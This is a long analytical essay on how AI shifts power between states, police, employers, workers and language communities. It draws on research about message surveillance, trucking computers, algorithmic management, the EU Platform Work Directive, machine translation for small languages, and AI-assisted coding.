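Keyword filters already find posts that contain a forbidden phrase, and China combines automated filters with human censors to remove forbidden posts. A language model can also flag a message that invites friends for "a walk" past city hall on the day of a banned march. It can summarize a thousand conversations for an official or look for connections between them. In the United States, the Electronic Frontier Foundation says that Flock has expanded into devices that listen continuously for voices, which could let such systems monitor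 speech too.

A made-up example shows how much labor AI monitoring could save. Suppose people in a city send 10 million messages a day, and 100 of them are about organizing a protest. An officer who reads one message a minute for eight hours gets through 480, so reading everything would take more than 20,000 officers. Suppose a model finds 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags one in every thousand of the rest. The police then have about 10,090 flagged messages to read, which takes about 21 officers.

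Fewer than 1% of the people whose messages the model flagged were organizing anything. A police force that must convince a court still needs the 21 officers and much more investigation, but a government that only wants to frighten people could skip the checking and call in everyone on the list. Errors therefore limit surveillance most where courts protect the innocent, and they may do little to restrain a government willing to punish the wrong people.

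A government also needs access to messages before it can use a model to read them. The Stasi got letters through the post office, but a modern government needs messaging companies to hand over what people write, or spyware on people's phones, and it gets little from messages whose encryption it cannot break. As reading messages becomes easier, the companies that store private messages become a more important check, since they may be the last people outside the government who can refuse to cooperate. Employers often don't need this cooperation because they own the systems their workers write on.

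### When citizens watch the police

Outsiders can use the same tools to monitor officials. Most of what the public knows about Flock comes from people who went through police records. EFF collected Flock search logs through public records requests and says this work led to state and federal investigations and to lawsuits. DeFlock The USA publishes a map of cameras, and its *When the Watchers Get Watched* (December 2026) reported that two officers in southern Illinois faced charges over alleged misuse of the system.

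AI also makes this work cheaper. Reading all 12 million searches at five seconds each would take one person more than eight years of full-time work. A language model could sort them in far less time and pick out the ones that might concern a protest or a former spouse. The gain is larger for a small newspaper that could never have hired a team of readers than for a police force that already has analysts.

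But getting the records is usually harder than reading them. Police can look up a stranger's car in seconds, while EFF had to request the logs under public records laws. It published its protest findings in November 2025, three months after prosecutors had charged the driver who gestured at the Border Patrol. Residents could put up their own cameras to photograph passing police cars, but they could not add the records of thousands of other towns or make a driver stop and answer questions.

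The logs also contain only what officers choose to enter. Flock has said that officers will have to select a specific crime as the reason for a search. This could discourage some abuses, but EFF expects officers to use it to disguise others. A reporter may learn less from the log if an officer picks "assault" from a menu instead of typing "protest". A reporter who suspects an officer of lying lacks the police's power to investigate, and often has to find a source inside the department or wait for a court case.

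Proof of abuse has no effect until someone with authority acts on it. An officer who uses a police database to stalk someone loses access only if a police chief, prosecutor or judge intervenes, and a city's cameras stay up unless the council votes to remove them. Citizens who monitor the police therefore depend on other parts of the state being willing to act against the police. If those institutions are independent, cheap analysis can make them more effective by bringing them cases they would have missed. But publishing the evidence may mainly help the police identify who collected it if the courts answer to the same ruler as the police.

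China is partly open to such scrutiny. Beraja and colleagues used purchase records from a central database kept by China's finance ministry, and news reports of thousands of local protests. Some scholars think that China's leaders tolerate reporting on local unrest because they learn from it what local officials would rather hide. If so, the reporting gives the central government more power over its own officials, and it will last only as long as China's leaders find it useful.

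## Digital monitoring of workers

Employers can measure workers' results, such as the number of parcels a courier delivers (output monitoring), or their conduct, such as the courier's route, speed and breaks (input monitoring). Prendergast (2002), in *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives*, linked this choice to who decides how the work is done. Employers that measure results can let workers decide how to achieve them, while employers that measure conduct need to know what conduct they want, so they tend to give the instructions too.

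Prendergast gives the example of a construction company with projects in Canada and Armenia. The company knows how to do business in Canada, so headquarters makes most of the decisions there, checks how the manager works and pays a salary with a small bonus. It knows little about Armenia, so it lets the manager there decide and ties that manager's pay to the project's profit. Similarly, in the studies Prendergast reviewed, sharecroppers kept a larger share of the harvest where farming was riskier. The standard theory predicted a smaller share, because workers dislike having their pay depend on luck. Paying for results works less well where results are easy to fake, for example if the manager in Armenia can doctor the accounts.

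Suppose a courier has 120 parcels to deliver in nine hours. Under output monitoring, the company pays $1.50 per parcel, or $180 for the full load, and the courier chooses the route and the breaks. Under input monitoring, it pays $20 an hour, which also comes to $180, but an app sets the order of the stops and reports any that last more than three minutes. If the courier knows a shortcut that saves an hour, they can take it and go home early under output monitoring, but under input monitoring the app reports them for leaving the route. If a closed bridge leaves 30 parcels undelivered, however, the courier loses $45 under output monitoring and nothing under input monitoring.

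If technology makes conduct cheaper to measure, employers should do more directing and less delegating, as long as they know what to ask for.

### Computers in American trucks

Until the late 1980s, a trucking company knew little about a truck on the road except whether it arrived on time. Drivers could speed, which wears out the truck, and use the time they saved for a longer break. One solution was to hire drivers who owned their trucks and so paid for the wear themselves.

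Ownership also gave these drivers power. Baker and Hubbard, in *Contractibility and Asset Ownership* (2004), explain that companies often arrange a truck's return load only around the time the truck reaches its destination. Some loads involve a long wait or a dangerous area. By industry custom, drivers who owned their trucks could refuse a load and drive away. A company driver could quit, but then had to find another way home.

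Two kinds of on-board computer then gave companies more information.

| | Trip recorder | Live tracking system |
|---|---|---|
| What it records | Speed, acceleration, fuel use and when the engine runs | The same, plus the truck's location |
| When the company sees it | After the truck returns | During the trip |
| Text messages to and from the driver | No | Yes |
| Price in 1992 | About $500 | $3,000 to $4,000 |

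Almost no trucks had either device in 1987, but about a fifth did by 1992. Over those five years, the share of tractor-trailers driven by their owners fell from 14.6 to 10.1 percent. Baker and Hubbard attribute between a quarter and a half of that drop to the computers, or roughly 1 to 2 percentage points.

To separate the effect of the computers from other causes, they used census surveys of more than 54,000 trucks. They sorted the trucks into narrow groups, such as California trucks that carried food long distances in refrigerated trailers, and found that driver ownership fell most in the groups that installed the most computers. This comparison gives the lower estimate of a quarter. It measures each group against itself five years earlier, so lasting differences between groups cannot explain the result.

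Conditions within a group could still have changed. If return loads became more common on some routes, companies there might have bought computers and also stopped using drivers who could refuse loads. Baker and Hubbard therefore used the type of cargo as an instrument. Companies that haul petroleum or chemicals have extra reasons to install computers, such as showing insurers how their drivers drive. But once a truck is empty, its last cargo should not affect the bargaining over its next load. This method gives the higher estimate, a half.

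When trucks got computers, driver ownership also fell more among those that could pick up a return load than among those that usually came back empty, such as logging trucks. This suggests that companies gained from no longer having to bargain with drivers who could refuse.

The size of the effect is uncertain. When Baker and Hubbard measured the change in percentage points across all groups, they could not distinguish the overall effect from zero. However, nearly half the groups had no owner-drivers in either year, so they had none to lose. The effect was also smaller from 1992 to 1997, when few companies were adding trip recorders.

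Fuel records suggest that the monitoring changed how people drove. Long-haul trucks with trip recorders got better mileage, and the improvement was 0.16 miles per gallon greater for company drivers than for owner-drivers, who already had a reason to drive carefully. That difference was worth about $620 a year for a truck that traveled 100,000 miles, which is more than a recorder cost. The evidence for the difference is fairly weak, partly because few owner-drivers had recorders.

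### Monitoring and coordination

The two devices had different effects on which companies owned the trucks. *Make versus Buy in Trucking* (Baker and Hubbard, 2003) studied whether businesses with goods to ship used their own trucks or hired a trucking company.

Trip recorders shifted work to businesses' own truck fleets. These businesses often want drivers to unload and sort goods as well as drive. Without a recorder, a driver can spend extra time unloading and make it up by speeding. Live tracking shifted work to trucking companies, because a dispatcher who knows where every truck is can find each one's next load sooner.

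The share of trucks in businesses' own fleets rose by about 2 percentage points more where the share of trucks with trip recorders rose by 20 points more than elsewhere. Replacing those recorders with live tracking was associated with a shift of about 3 points away from businesses' own fleets. These figures come from comparing groups of trucks over time. When Baker and Hubbard used instrumental variables, they could not clearly separate the effect of monitoring from that of coordination.

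They conclude that in trucking, better monitoring led to larger firms that did more of their work in-house, while better coordination led to smaller, more specialized ones. In both cases, firms watched drivers more closely. A live tracking system can help an independent trucking company compete and also let its dispatcher redirect a driver mid-trip, much as data networks let headquarters send instructions to the plants that Bloom and colleagues studied.

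### Software that manages people

Trip recorders only gave information to human managers. Algorithmic management is the use of software, sometimes including AI, to do some or all of a manager's work. The software may assign shifts, give workers their next task, track their speed or score their performance.

The most comparable figures come from *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), for which the OECD, an intergovernmental research organization, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. A summary, *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, reports that 90 percent of the American managers said their firms used at least one algorithmic management tool, compared with an average of 79 percent in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40 percent in Japan. More than three-quarters of the American managers said their firms used at least ten of the 15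 tools in the survey.

The definition behind these figures includes ordinary software that draws up schedules or records working hours, so the figures do not show that AI supervises most workers. In the four European countries, 69 percent of managers reported tools that give instructions and 67 percent tools that monitor, but only 35 percent reported tools that evaluate. Across all six countries, 23 percent reported software that rewards good performance and 14 percent software that punishes poor performance.

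Managers who used the tools seem to have gained autonomy. Sixty percent said their decisions had improved, which the OECD links to better information, faster decisions and more freedom to decide. But 28 percent said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision, and 27 percent said they could not follow the software's logic. The survey did not include the people these managers supervised, so it does not show how much autonomy those workers lost or gained.

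Delivery and ride-hailing companies often combine the two systems in Prendergast's theory. They pay by the job, so workers bear the risk of a slow day, but they also direct and score how people work. Many workers own their vehicles, as the independent truckers did. But ownership gives them less power to refuse monitoring than it gave the truckers, because the company controls access to customers.

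*EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes research in a dozen countries by the campaign group Human Rights Watch. Drivers said they accepted rides they thought unsafe because refusing could lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk. In the group's survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated their account at least once. Nearly half of those, or roughly one in seven of all the workers surveyed, were later cleared of wrongdoing.

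Pay can also be very low. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a 2026 report on about 1,000 delivery workers in Paris and Bordeaux who made under €4 an hour after expenses, roughly one-third of the French minimum wage. But this does not show that the software lowered their pay. Self-employed couriers have no right to a minimum wage, and a large supply of willing workers could keep pay low even if a human dispatcher assigned every order. Researchers would need to compare similar couriers with and without the software to isolate its effect.

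### Arguments for monitoring

Safety is one reason to monitor workers. A driver who speeds to earn a longer break endangers other people, and a recorder makes speeding harder to hide. Some of the tools in the OECD survey track fatigue or health and safety. The fuel savings in trucking are consistent with steadier driving, though Baker and Hubbard did not measure accidents. The safety benefit also depends on what the software penalizes, since penalizing speeding may protect drivers but penalizing refused rides may endanger them.

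Monitoring might also make evaluations fairer, because a supervisor who favors a friend has to justify an evaluation that the records contradict. Managers in the United States commonly said the tools reduced bias, while those in Europe and Japan were more likely to say the tools had no effect on it or increased it. Customer ratings are a particular problem, because a prejudiced customer can lower a worker's score without anyone at the company noticing.

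Without monitoring, an employer cannot see what remote staff are doing, just as trucking companies could not see their drivers before on-board computers. It may insist that staff come to the office, or pay them only for results. If it can monitor them, it may be willing to offer a regular wage to someone working from home. That person can then live elsewhere but has less freedom in how to spend the working day. Someone whose employer already trusted them to work from home loses some of that freedom and gains nothing in return. Monitoring tools can also be intrusive. Some analyze the content or tone of calls and emails, although European firms use these less than tools that track working time or finished tasks.

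Monitoring can also lead employers to give workers more varied jobs. Trip recorders led businesses to shift work to their own fleets mainly for goods that drivers could usefully help unload, such as packaged food. Baker and Hubbard take this as a sign that businesses could now trust drivers with tasks besides driving, though their data did not record which tasks the drivers performed.

### Using the records against the employer

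Workers can use monitoring data too. A location log can prove that a late courier spent forty minutes waiting at a restaurant, and a speed record can clear a driver after a crash. But the company usually holds the data, so workers may need help from a court or regulator to get it or to challenge how the company used it.

In 2020, a court in Bologna, Italy, ruled that the delivery company Deliveroo's system unlawfully penalized workers by giving them less access to shifts if they missed work, even if they had been sick or on strike. Workers gain power in a strike by withholding their labor together. Software that treats strikers as unreliable workers can weaken that power even if no manager decides to punish the strike.

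In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts without properly informing the drivers or providing adequate human review, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). The case grew out of complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber's system could suspend drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and persistently low ratings could lead to permanent removal. Uber said it would appeal.

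The investigation covered 2018 to 2022, and the fine came about four years after that period ended. A driver can lose an income overnight and needs a remedy much sooner.

### The EU Platform Work Directive

The European Union (EU) adopted the Platform Work Directive in 2024 to give platform workers rights without their having to file a separate lawsuit each time. Member states must write its rules into national law by December 2, 2026. About 43 million people in the EU work through platforms.

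Under the directive, a platform that controls someone's work counts as that person's employer unless it can prove otherwise. This makes it harder for a company to direct people as it would employees while leaving them with the risks of running a business. A platform that wants to use freelancers has a reason to give them more freedom.

The directive also limits what the software may do and gives workers ways to respond:

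- Platforms must tell workers about the automated systems that monitor them and make decisions about them.
- Only a human may decide to suspend or dismiss someone.
- Workers can ask for a human review of important decisions and contest them, as The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reports.
- Platforms may not process data about workers' emotional or psychological state.
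- Platforms must consult workers' representatives before changing their systems, and must provide a private channel where workers can talk and organize.

The private channel helps because couriers who get their orders from an app may not know one another, which leaves them weaker than factory workers who meet every day. Human review may help less if the reviewer has little time or, like many of the managers in the OECD survey, cannot follow the software's logic.

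Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia had implemented the directive by the deadline, Haász (2026) reports in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. About ten other countries had finished public consultations or published plans. Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met some of the requirements. Simet and Bacciarelli, writing the day before the deadline, counted eight countries that had not published a draft law, including Germany and Denmark.

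The EU's Court of Justice can fine governments for such delays. In 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for implementing a directive on whistle-blowers late. But a country can also pass a weak law on time. Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* that unions warn some governments plan to use the new legislation to weaken existing protections.

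Platforms may also avoid becoming employers by hiring through subcontractors. A courier could then have an employment contract with a small firm while a much larger company's app assigns the work. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) supports a ban on subcontracting and reports that Germany's upper house of parliament has suggested requiring food-delivery platforms to employ their couriers directly.

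The directive applies only to platform work, so it does not cover most of the workplaces in the OECD survey. A warehouse employee whose scanner sets the pace gets none of these new rights. However, the data protection law that Uber broke restricts any employer's use of fully automated decisions that have serious consequences for a worker.

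## Machine translation

Machine translation is the strongest candidate for a capability that spreads power, because translation apps cost little or nothing and take no special skill or data. A courier who can't read an employer's contract may need only a phone, whereas getting the employer's records to use against it usually takes a court or regulator. People who wanted to trade, sue or see a doctor in a foreign language used to have to pay an interpreter, bring a bilingual relative or learn the language. Google Translate now handles about a trillion words a month for more than a billion users, in nearly 250 languages (Colliander, 2026, *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden*).

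### What changed on eBay

The eBay system that raised exports by 10.9 percent replaced Microsoft's Bing Translator. When someone in Latin America searched in Spanish, the software translated the search into English, found matching items and showed their titles in Spanish. In an example from Brynjolfsson and colleagues, Bing translated "ropa femenina" as "clothes female", while eBay's system produced "women's clothing". MIT News reports that language experts accepted 90 percent of the new system's Spanish titles, compared with 82 percent of Bing's. A moderate improvement in translation was enough to increase trade noticeably.

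The researchers compared American exports on eBay to Spanish-speaking Latin America with exports to countries that did not get the new system. The two had followed similar trends for a year beforehand. Sellers might have diverted goods from other countries to Latin America, which would exaggerate the effect, so the researchers also compared the eBay exports with American exports to the same Latin American countries outside eBay, and found similar results. A 2018 draft of the study put the increase at 17.5 percent, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

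Exports rose most for cheap items, items with long titles and sales to inexperienced eBay buyers. Clothing, antiques, jewelry and art gained more than phones and books, according to NBER's *AI Improves Translation, Facilitates International Trade*. A buyer can find a phone by its model number but needs the seller's description to judge a ring, so translation helps sellers of unusual goods more than sellers of standard ones.

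These results don't show whether small sellers gained more than large ones. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) examines this on another platform, where hundreds of thousands of mostly small businesses sell to more than 100 countries. In 2024 the platform ran a randomized test on 1.8 million people who searched in Arabic, Japanese or Polish. Some had their searches translated by AI that also inferred what they were looking for, while the others got a more literal translation. The AI raised sales by 2.9 percent. The gains looked larger for small and new sellers, but the estimates were too imprecise to confirm this. One of the researchers worked for the platform, and two others consulted for it.

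The same platform employs customer-service agents in the Philippines who work in English, because native speakers for each market would cost about three times as much. When AI translated their chats, customer satisfaction rose 5.2 percent, according to the company's own analysis. The platform could then offer better service in many languages without hiring people who spoke them.

### Translators and bilingual workers

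Translators lose some of their bargaining power when clients have a cheap alternative. *Lost in translation* (VoxEU, 2025) summarizes a study by Llanos-Paredes and Frey, who compared 695 local labor markets in the United States after Google Translate became a phone app in 2010. Translators' employment suffered where adoption of the app was higher. Those places could differ in other ways, but an instrumental variable for adoption and several checks on unrelated outcomes supported the result. Frey estimates that the country would otherwise have added about 28,000 more translator jobs between 2010 and 2023.

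The OECD found that machine translation did not replace language professionals between 2015 and 2019, and that their number in the United States had almost tripled over 20 years. These findings and Frey's estimate can both be true, because his estimate includes jobs that employers never created. More recently, the profession has begun to shrink. The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* reports that translators' share of American jobs has fallen almost 20 percent from its peak, and that correcting a machine's draft pays about half the usual rate.

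Llanos-Paredes and Frey also found less demand for all five foreign languages they studied, including Spanish and Chinese, across many occupations. When everyone has a translator, knowing the dominant language is less of an advantage, but so is knowing a second language. A bilingual receptionist at an American clinic, perhaps the child of immigrants, had a skill that most applicants lacked, but the clinic may now manage without it.

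Frey forecasts that small firms in places such as Nairobi and Dhaka will gain because machine translation will let them bid for projects abroad. But a firm in Dhaka that bids for work in Paris will also compete with other bidders who use the same app.

### Courts, hospitals and asylum offices

In public services, the alternative to machine translation is often no interpreter at all. *Court Interpreter Shortages Leave Defendants Waiting for Justice* (Austin, 2026) reports that Cook County, which includes Chicago, has fewer than 30 full-time court interpreters, and that low pay and stressful conditions make it hard to recruit more. A defendant who has to wait for an interpreter is worse off than one who speaks English, even if the court otherwise treats them equally. Hospitals also struggle to find interpreters at short notice. In *Lost in translation*, an *Irish Times* column, Emerson (2026)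 argues that if AI translation can work in an emergency department, it can work in most places.

When translation fails, the person with less power is often the one harmed by the mistake. The Professional Interpreter's *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (2026) describes a man whom police arrested because software had translated an innocent greeting as a threat. In another case, a court excluded evidence because a machine had failed to convey a police officer's question. An interpreter writes the blog and so has a stake in the subject, and a collection of bad cases can't show how common they are. Still, the judge could examine what the machine had done before the evidence counted against anyone, while the arrested man lost his freedom before any such review.

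Experts cited by Colliander warn that errors become harder to find as translations sound more natural. Two people using a phone to translate their conversation usually can't check the translation, since neither speaks the other's language. A human interpreter can notice a puzzled face and ask what the person meant.

Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, had AI models translate English sentences into another language and back again, and used three other models to judge how much of the meaning survived. Numbers, dates and idioms mostly survived. The most consistent failure was losing track of who had done what when a passage involved two people of the same gender. In one example, "she dismissed his concerns" came back as "the concerns were dismissed". Such an error would hardly matter in a product review, but an asylum claim can depend on whether a soldier or a neighbor made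 a threat.

Free translation also helps people submit evidence they could not otherwise afford to translate. *AA v SOSHD* (Lee, 2026) describes how a British immigration and asylum tribunal had to consider how much weight to give a witness letter translated with ChatGPT. If tribunals trust such translations less than professional ones, applicants who can pay for a professional will keep part of their advantage, but if tribunals trust both equally, an unnoticed error could decide a case.

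### Large and small languages

Translation quality also depends heavily on the language. Burkert and colleagues, who work for the translation company RWS, tested 53 models on 29 languages besides English. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models averaged 0.88 for German and 0.87 for French, but only 0.31 for Guarani, 0.30 for Quechua and 0.29 for Fijian. Scores closely followed the amount of text in each language on the web, where models get much of their training data.

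The gap is narrowing. For the ten languages with the least support, the average score rose from 0.33 for the earliest models, from 2024, to 0.51 for models from mid-2026, and the best recent models reached about 0.74. But the test covered only languages with a settled written standard. It left out Kurdish, for example, which has two competing standards and two scripts. Such languages may score lower, and a company that supports only one variety of a language could give that variety an advantage over the other.

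Translation quality also varies among small languages. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation*, Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra (2026) asked people to rate translations from English into two West African languages. Translations into Hausa scored 4.0 to 4.5 out of 5, while those into Fongbe scored 1.0 to 2.2. OpenAI's GPT-4o did best for Hausa and Google's Gemini for Fongbe.

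A German business that dislikes its supplier can switch to one of many others of similar quality. Speakers of a small language may have only one usable supplier, or none, so they have little leverage. They bring in little revenue, so the supplier loses little if it neglects their language in the next version. Switching can also be expensive. AI companies charge by the token, a short piece of text, and their systems divide the same text into different numbers of tokens. Burkert and colleagues found that, at the same price per token, Khmer text could cost about six times as much with one company as with another.

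A language can get good machine translation without many speakers or much web text. Maltese scored about 0.74, far above what its small web presence would predict. Burkert and colleagues suggest that this is because Maltese is an official language of the European Union, which brings steady investment and carefully translated documents. A state also pays for AI in Tibetan and Uyghur, but it does so to monitor what their speakers say.

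### How a language stops giving cover

If few police officers can read Tibetan, those who can will probably start with the messages of people they already suspect, which gives everyone else some protection. Software that translates every message removes that protection.

Machine translation can help a government monitor people even when it is often wrong. Suppose software translates any one sentence correctly half the time, and its mistakes are independent. If a student sends five one-sentence messages about a banned march, the software has a 97 percent chance of translating at least one correctly. If the student later flees abroad and needs the same software to translate five sentences of an asylum statement, it has only a 3 percent chance of getting them all right.

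| Chance of getting a sentence right | Police understand at least one of five messages | All five sentences of the statement are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 3% |
| 70% | 99.8% | 17% |
| 90% | More than 99.9% | 59% |

The example leaves out false alarms, but a government willing to question innocent people can tolerate them. Speakers of a small language may therefore lose the privacy it gives them years before they get a translator they can rely on. The errors that Burkert and colleagues found support this conclusion, since a translation can be wrong about who did what and still reveal what a message is about.

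The Chinese state has continued to fund work on minority languages, which large commercial models such as DeepSeek handle poorly, according to Ryan and colleagues. In June 2025 the authorities in Lhasa, the capital of Tibet, announced a project to develop Tibetan-language models, partly for the city's "long-term stability". Three months later, the Tibet branch of the phone company China Mobile sought a contractor to move a Tibetan model to new servers, which suggests that it already had one.

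The education ministry's laboratory in Beijing is working toward a monitoring platform that would translate, follow topics as they spread, judge the feelings behind posts and give officials early warning. It would use pictures, emoticons and video as well as text. For Uyghurs, this would add to the facial-recognition cameras they already live under.

The laboratory also wants to cover countries along the Belt and Road, China's program of investment abroad. More than a million people speak Uyghur in Central Asia and Turkey, and India and Nepal have Tibetan communities. A 2022 white paper from a Chinese AI association called language barriers "a major constraint" on counterterrorism and intelligence work in neighboring countries. *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026), an interview in Global Issues, describes the state as already extending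 its monitoring software to these communities. Emigrants living where the Chinese police have no power may therefore still put their relatives at risk by writing home.

Some of the same work produces services for residents. In 2025 DeepSeek launched a platform for government services in the border city of Khorgos that works in Uyghur and Kazakh as well as Chinese and Russian. But such tools may be worse than their publicity suggests. International Campaign for Tibet's *DeepZang* quotes users of a Chinese AI for Tibetan complaining that they had to pay to download it and that its translations were "nonsense". A few comments collected by a campaign group are weak evidence, though they are consistent with tests of other small languages.

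### Models that speakers build themselves

A language community can respond by building its own models, which may not need to be the largest. *Nsanku* (2026), a study of Ghanaian languages, cites an older test in which ChatGPT beat NLLB, a specialized translation model from Meta, on only 6 percent of languages with little data. General models have improved since then, but the result suggests that good data and a narrow purpose can make up for a model's smaller size.

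Speakers are also well placed to improve the data. *Nsanku* cites research which found that a Wikipedia-based word collection for Twi, a major language of Ghana, had only 935 words, and that the one for Yoruba consisted mostly of words from other languages. Any fluent speaker would have seen the problem. In New Zealand, the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media built speech recognition from recordings donated by speakers, and it has kept control of them instead of giving them to a large technology company.

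Control over the data matters because a published model works for anyone who downloads it, including the police. Māori speakers can weigh that risk against the benefits of sharing. For Uyghurs, almost any good public model of their language could help the authorities monitor them. Keeping the data private may not protect them for long, because the Beijing laboratory has already set up a group of six regional universities to share minority-language data.

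### Who gains

Machine translation spreads power to small exporters but exposes shops in the buyers' country to more competition. It also gives the platform leverage over sellers, who can take their translated product descriptions to another website but not the search system that matches Spanish queries to English titles.

Whether machine translation gives residents more power in dealing with public offices depends on what it replaces. Residents gain power if they would otherwise have had no interpreter or a long wait for one. If an office uses it to replace its interpreters, the office saves money, but residents lose someone who might have caught a misunderstanding. A right to a human interpreter when liberty, health or asylum is at stake would preserve most of the benefit, because machines could handle routine appointments and leave the few interpreters free for hearings.

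Machine translation centralizes power when a state wants to monitor a minority. Better software will eventually give Tibetan speakers a useful translator too, but it won't restore the privacy they had when officials couldn't read their language. Where courts keep the police out of private messages, speakers of a small language have much less to lose, and better translation mostly helps them.

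## AI that writes code and finds software flaws

Large businesses often run on software that their own programmers wrote and no other company has, such as a retailer's stock system or an insurer's pricing program. Such software has tended to help companies that were already large. Bessen (2020), in *Industry Concentration and Information Technology*, found that companies' investment in their own software was strongly linked to rising concentration, meaning that a few firms made a growing share of their industry's sales. This investment accounted for most of the rise, and the top four firms in each industry gained disproportionately.

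Companies outside the software industry spent $19 billion on internal software in 1985 and more than $240 billion a year recently, according to *Innovation faces huge obstacles from big tech*, a Becker's Hospital Review summary of an essay by Bessen. Large firms account for most of the increase. Over the past couple of decades, the chance that one of an industry's top four firms would lose its place within four years fell from over 20 percent to around 10 percent, according to EnterpriseAM, which also cites Bessen.

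Large firms can afford more software, so their size could explain their investment rather than result from it. Bessen used instrumental variables to address this. In the Capitalisn't interview *Why software actually slows innovation*, he said that productive firms grow more slowly in industries where the dominant firms invest most in such technology. Good small firms therefore seem to have trouble catching up, which suggests that rising concentration doesn't only reflect the best firms winning. All this evidence comes from years when writing software took many expensive programmers.

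### When the cost falls by nine tenths

A program costs about the same to write whether it handles a thousand orders or ten million. If it costs F a year and saves s on each order, it pays for itself only in a business with more than F/s orders a year.

Suppose a stock-control program costs $1 million a year and saves $2 per order. A business needs 500,000 orders a year to break even, so a chain with 10 million orders builds it and a rival with 100,000 does not. If AI cuts the cost to $100,000, the break-even point falls to 50,000 orders and the rival can build it too.

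However, the chain may also build more ambitious software. Suppose a program that forecasts demand would save another $2 per order but used to cost $30 million a year, which was too much even for the chain. Once the cost falls to $3 million a year, the chain builds the program, but the rival still can't afford to.

| | Chain's net saving per order | Rival's net saving per order | Chain's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
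| Before AI | $1.90 | $0 | $1.90 |
| Stock program costs a tenth as much | $1.99 | $1.00 | $0.99 |
| Chain also builds the forecasting program | $3.69 | $1.00 | $2.69 |

So cheaper code narrows the chain's lead if both businesses want the same software as before, and widens it if the chain finds enough new software to build. Bessen's spending figures suggest that large firms may well keep building more, since they spent far more on software after 1985 even as computers became much cheaper.

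The cost of the coding itself could plausibly fall by nine tenths. In *The Customer Is the Builder*, Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) report that the cheapest AI run to solve at least 60 percent of the tasks on one programming test cost $186.50 in December 2024 and $4.80 eight months later. But they point out that a business also has to check the software, move its data, host the program, maintain it and bear the cost of failures. If coding makes up 40 percent of the $1 million and only that part falls by nine tenths, the stock program still costs $640,000, and the rival would need 320,000 orders to justify it.

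### Rebuilt games and copied office programs

Companies usually sell games and other programs without the source code, the readable instructions that programmers write. Hobbyists reconstruct this code to fix old games, modify them or run them on new machines. Reconstructing a moderately sized game used to take a team of volunteers years.

In October 2026, decomp.dev, a website where these volunteers tracked their progress, announced it was closing because AI had broken the community side of the work. Koebler (2026) reports in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* that the site's administrator complained about people with AI subscriptions taking unfinished projects, completing them with AI and giving little back. More people can now rebuild a game, but the volunteers have lost influence over projects they started.

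The developer Maurice Heumann used AI agents to rebuild a 2009 Call of Duty game in three months. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* reports that his version has 99 percent of the game's functions and that 83 percent match the original exactly. Heumann, who does not pay for the AI himself, put the cost at about €1,200 with subscriptions and at least $200,000 without them. A hobbyist can afford only the subscription price, so access to this kind of work may depend on how AI companies set their prices.

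Reconstructing a game's code is an unusually favorable task for AI. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* explains that an AI can compile its reconstructed code, check automatically whether the result is identical to the original, and keep trying until it is. Many projects also built on five or six years of volunteers' work. A shop that wants a new ordering system has no original to compare it with, and someone has to decide what the system should do.

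The Craft suite is a more direct challenge to large companies. In 12 days its developers published open-source versions of 12 programs, including Adobe Photoshop, Microsoft Word and Excel, and AutoCAD. Malo and colleagues counted 2.6 million lines of code, and at least 61 percent of the recorded changes credited an AI as co-author. The project also received proposed changes from 876 outsiders. Its plans describe all 12 programs as early versions and rate the typical one as 50 percent ready for real work. That may be enough for someone who uses Photoshop only to crop pictures, but probably not for a design studio.

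Copying also hurts small companies. Koebler reports that small game developers say others regularly use AI to clone their games. A studio with one popular game may lose its main source of income, while Adobe has many other products and long-standing customers. Simple tools are also vulnerable to copying. Malo and colleagues found six open-source alternatives to Screen Studio, a screen-recording program, all of which appeared after the first coding agents arrived in February 2025. The software in Bessen's research is much harder to copy because competitors never see it.

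### More apps, few new users

Programmers who use AI write far more code, but much less of it reaches users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had been equally active in the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone.

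| Activity | Level after adopting all three, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Saved sets of changes (commits) | 2.8 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to steps that people still do, such as reviewing code and deciding when to release it. They estimate that more AI output is a poor substitute for this human effort. Developers chose when to adopt the tools, perhaps at the start of a busy project, so the researchers also studied non-AI coding tools in the same way and confirmed that the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand.

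The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimates that Apple's App Store received about 600,000 new apps in 2025 and another 560,000 in the first half of 2026, twice as many as in the first half of 2025 (cited in Sellers, 2026, *The number of new apps released in the App Store grew 30%*). Yet total downloads in that half-year grew by only 2 percent. Demirer and colleagues found that, across Apple's store and three others, total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not increase. A growing share of these apps failed to attract even a modest audience.

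More people can therefore publish an app. This matters to people who could never have hired a programmer, but it gives most new publishers little power over anyone. They still need Apple's approval to appear in the App Store, and the surge in submissions has strained Apple's review process.

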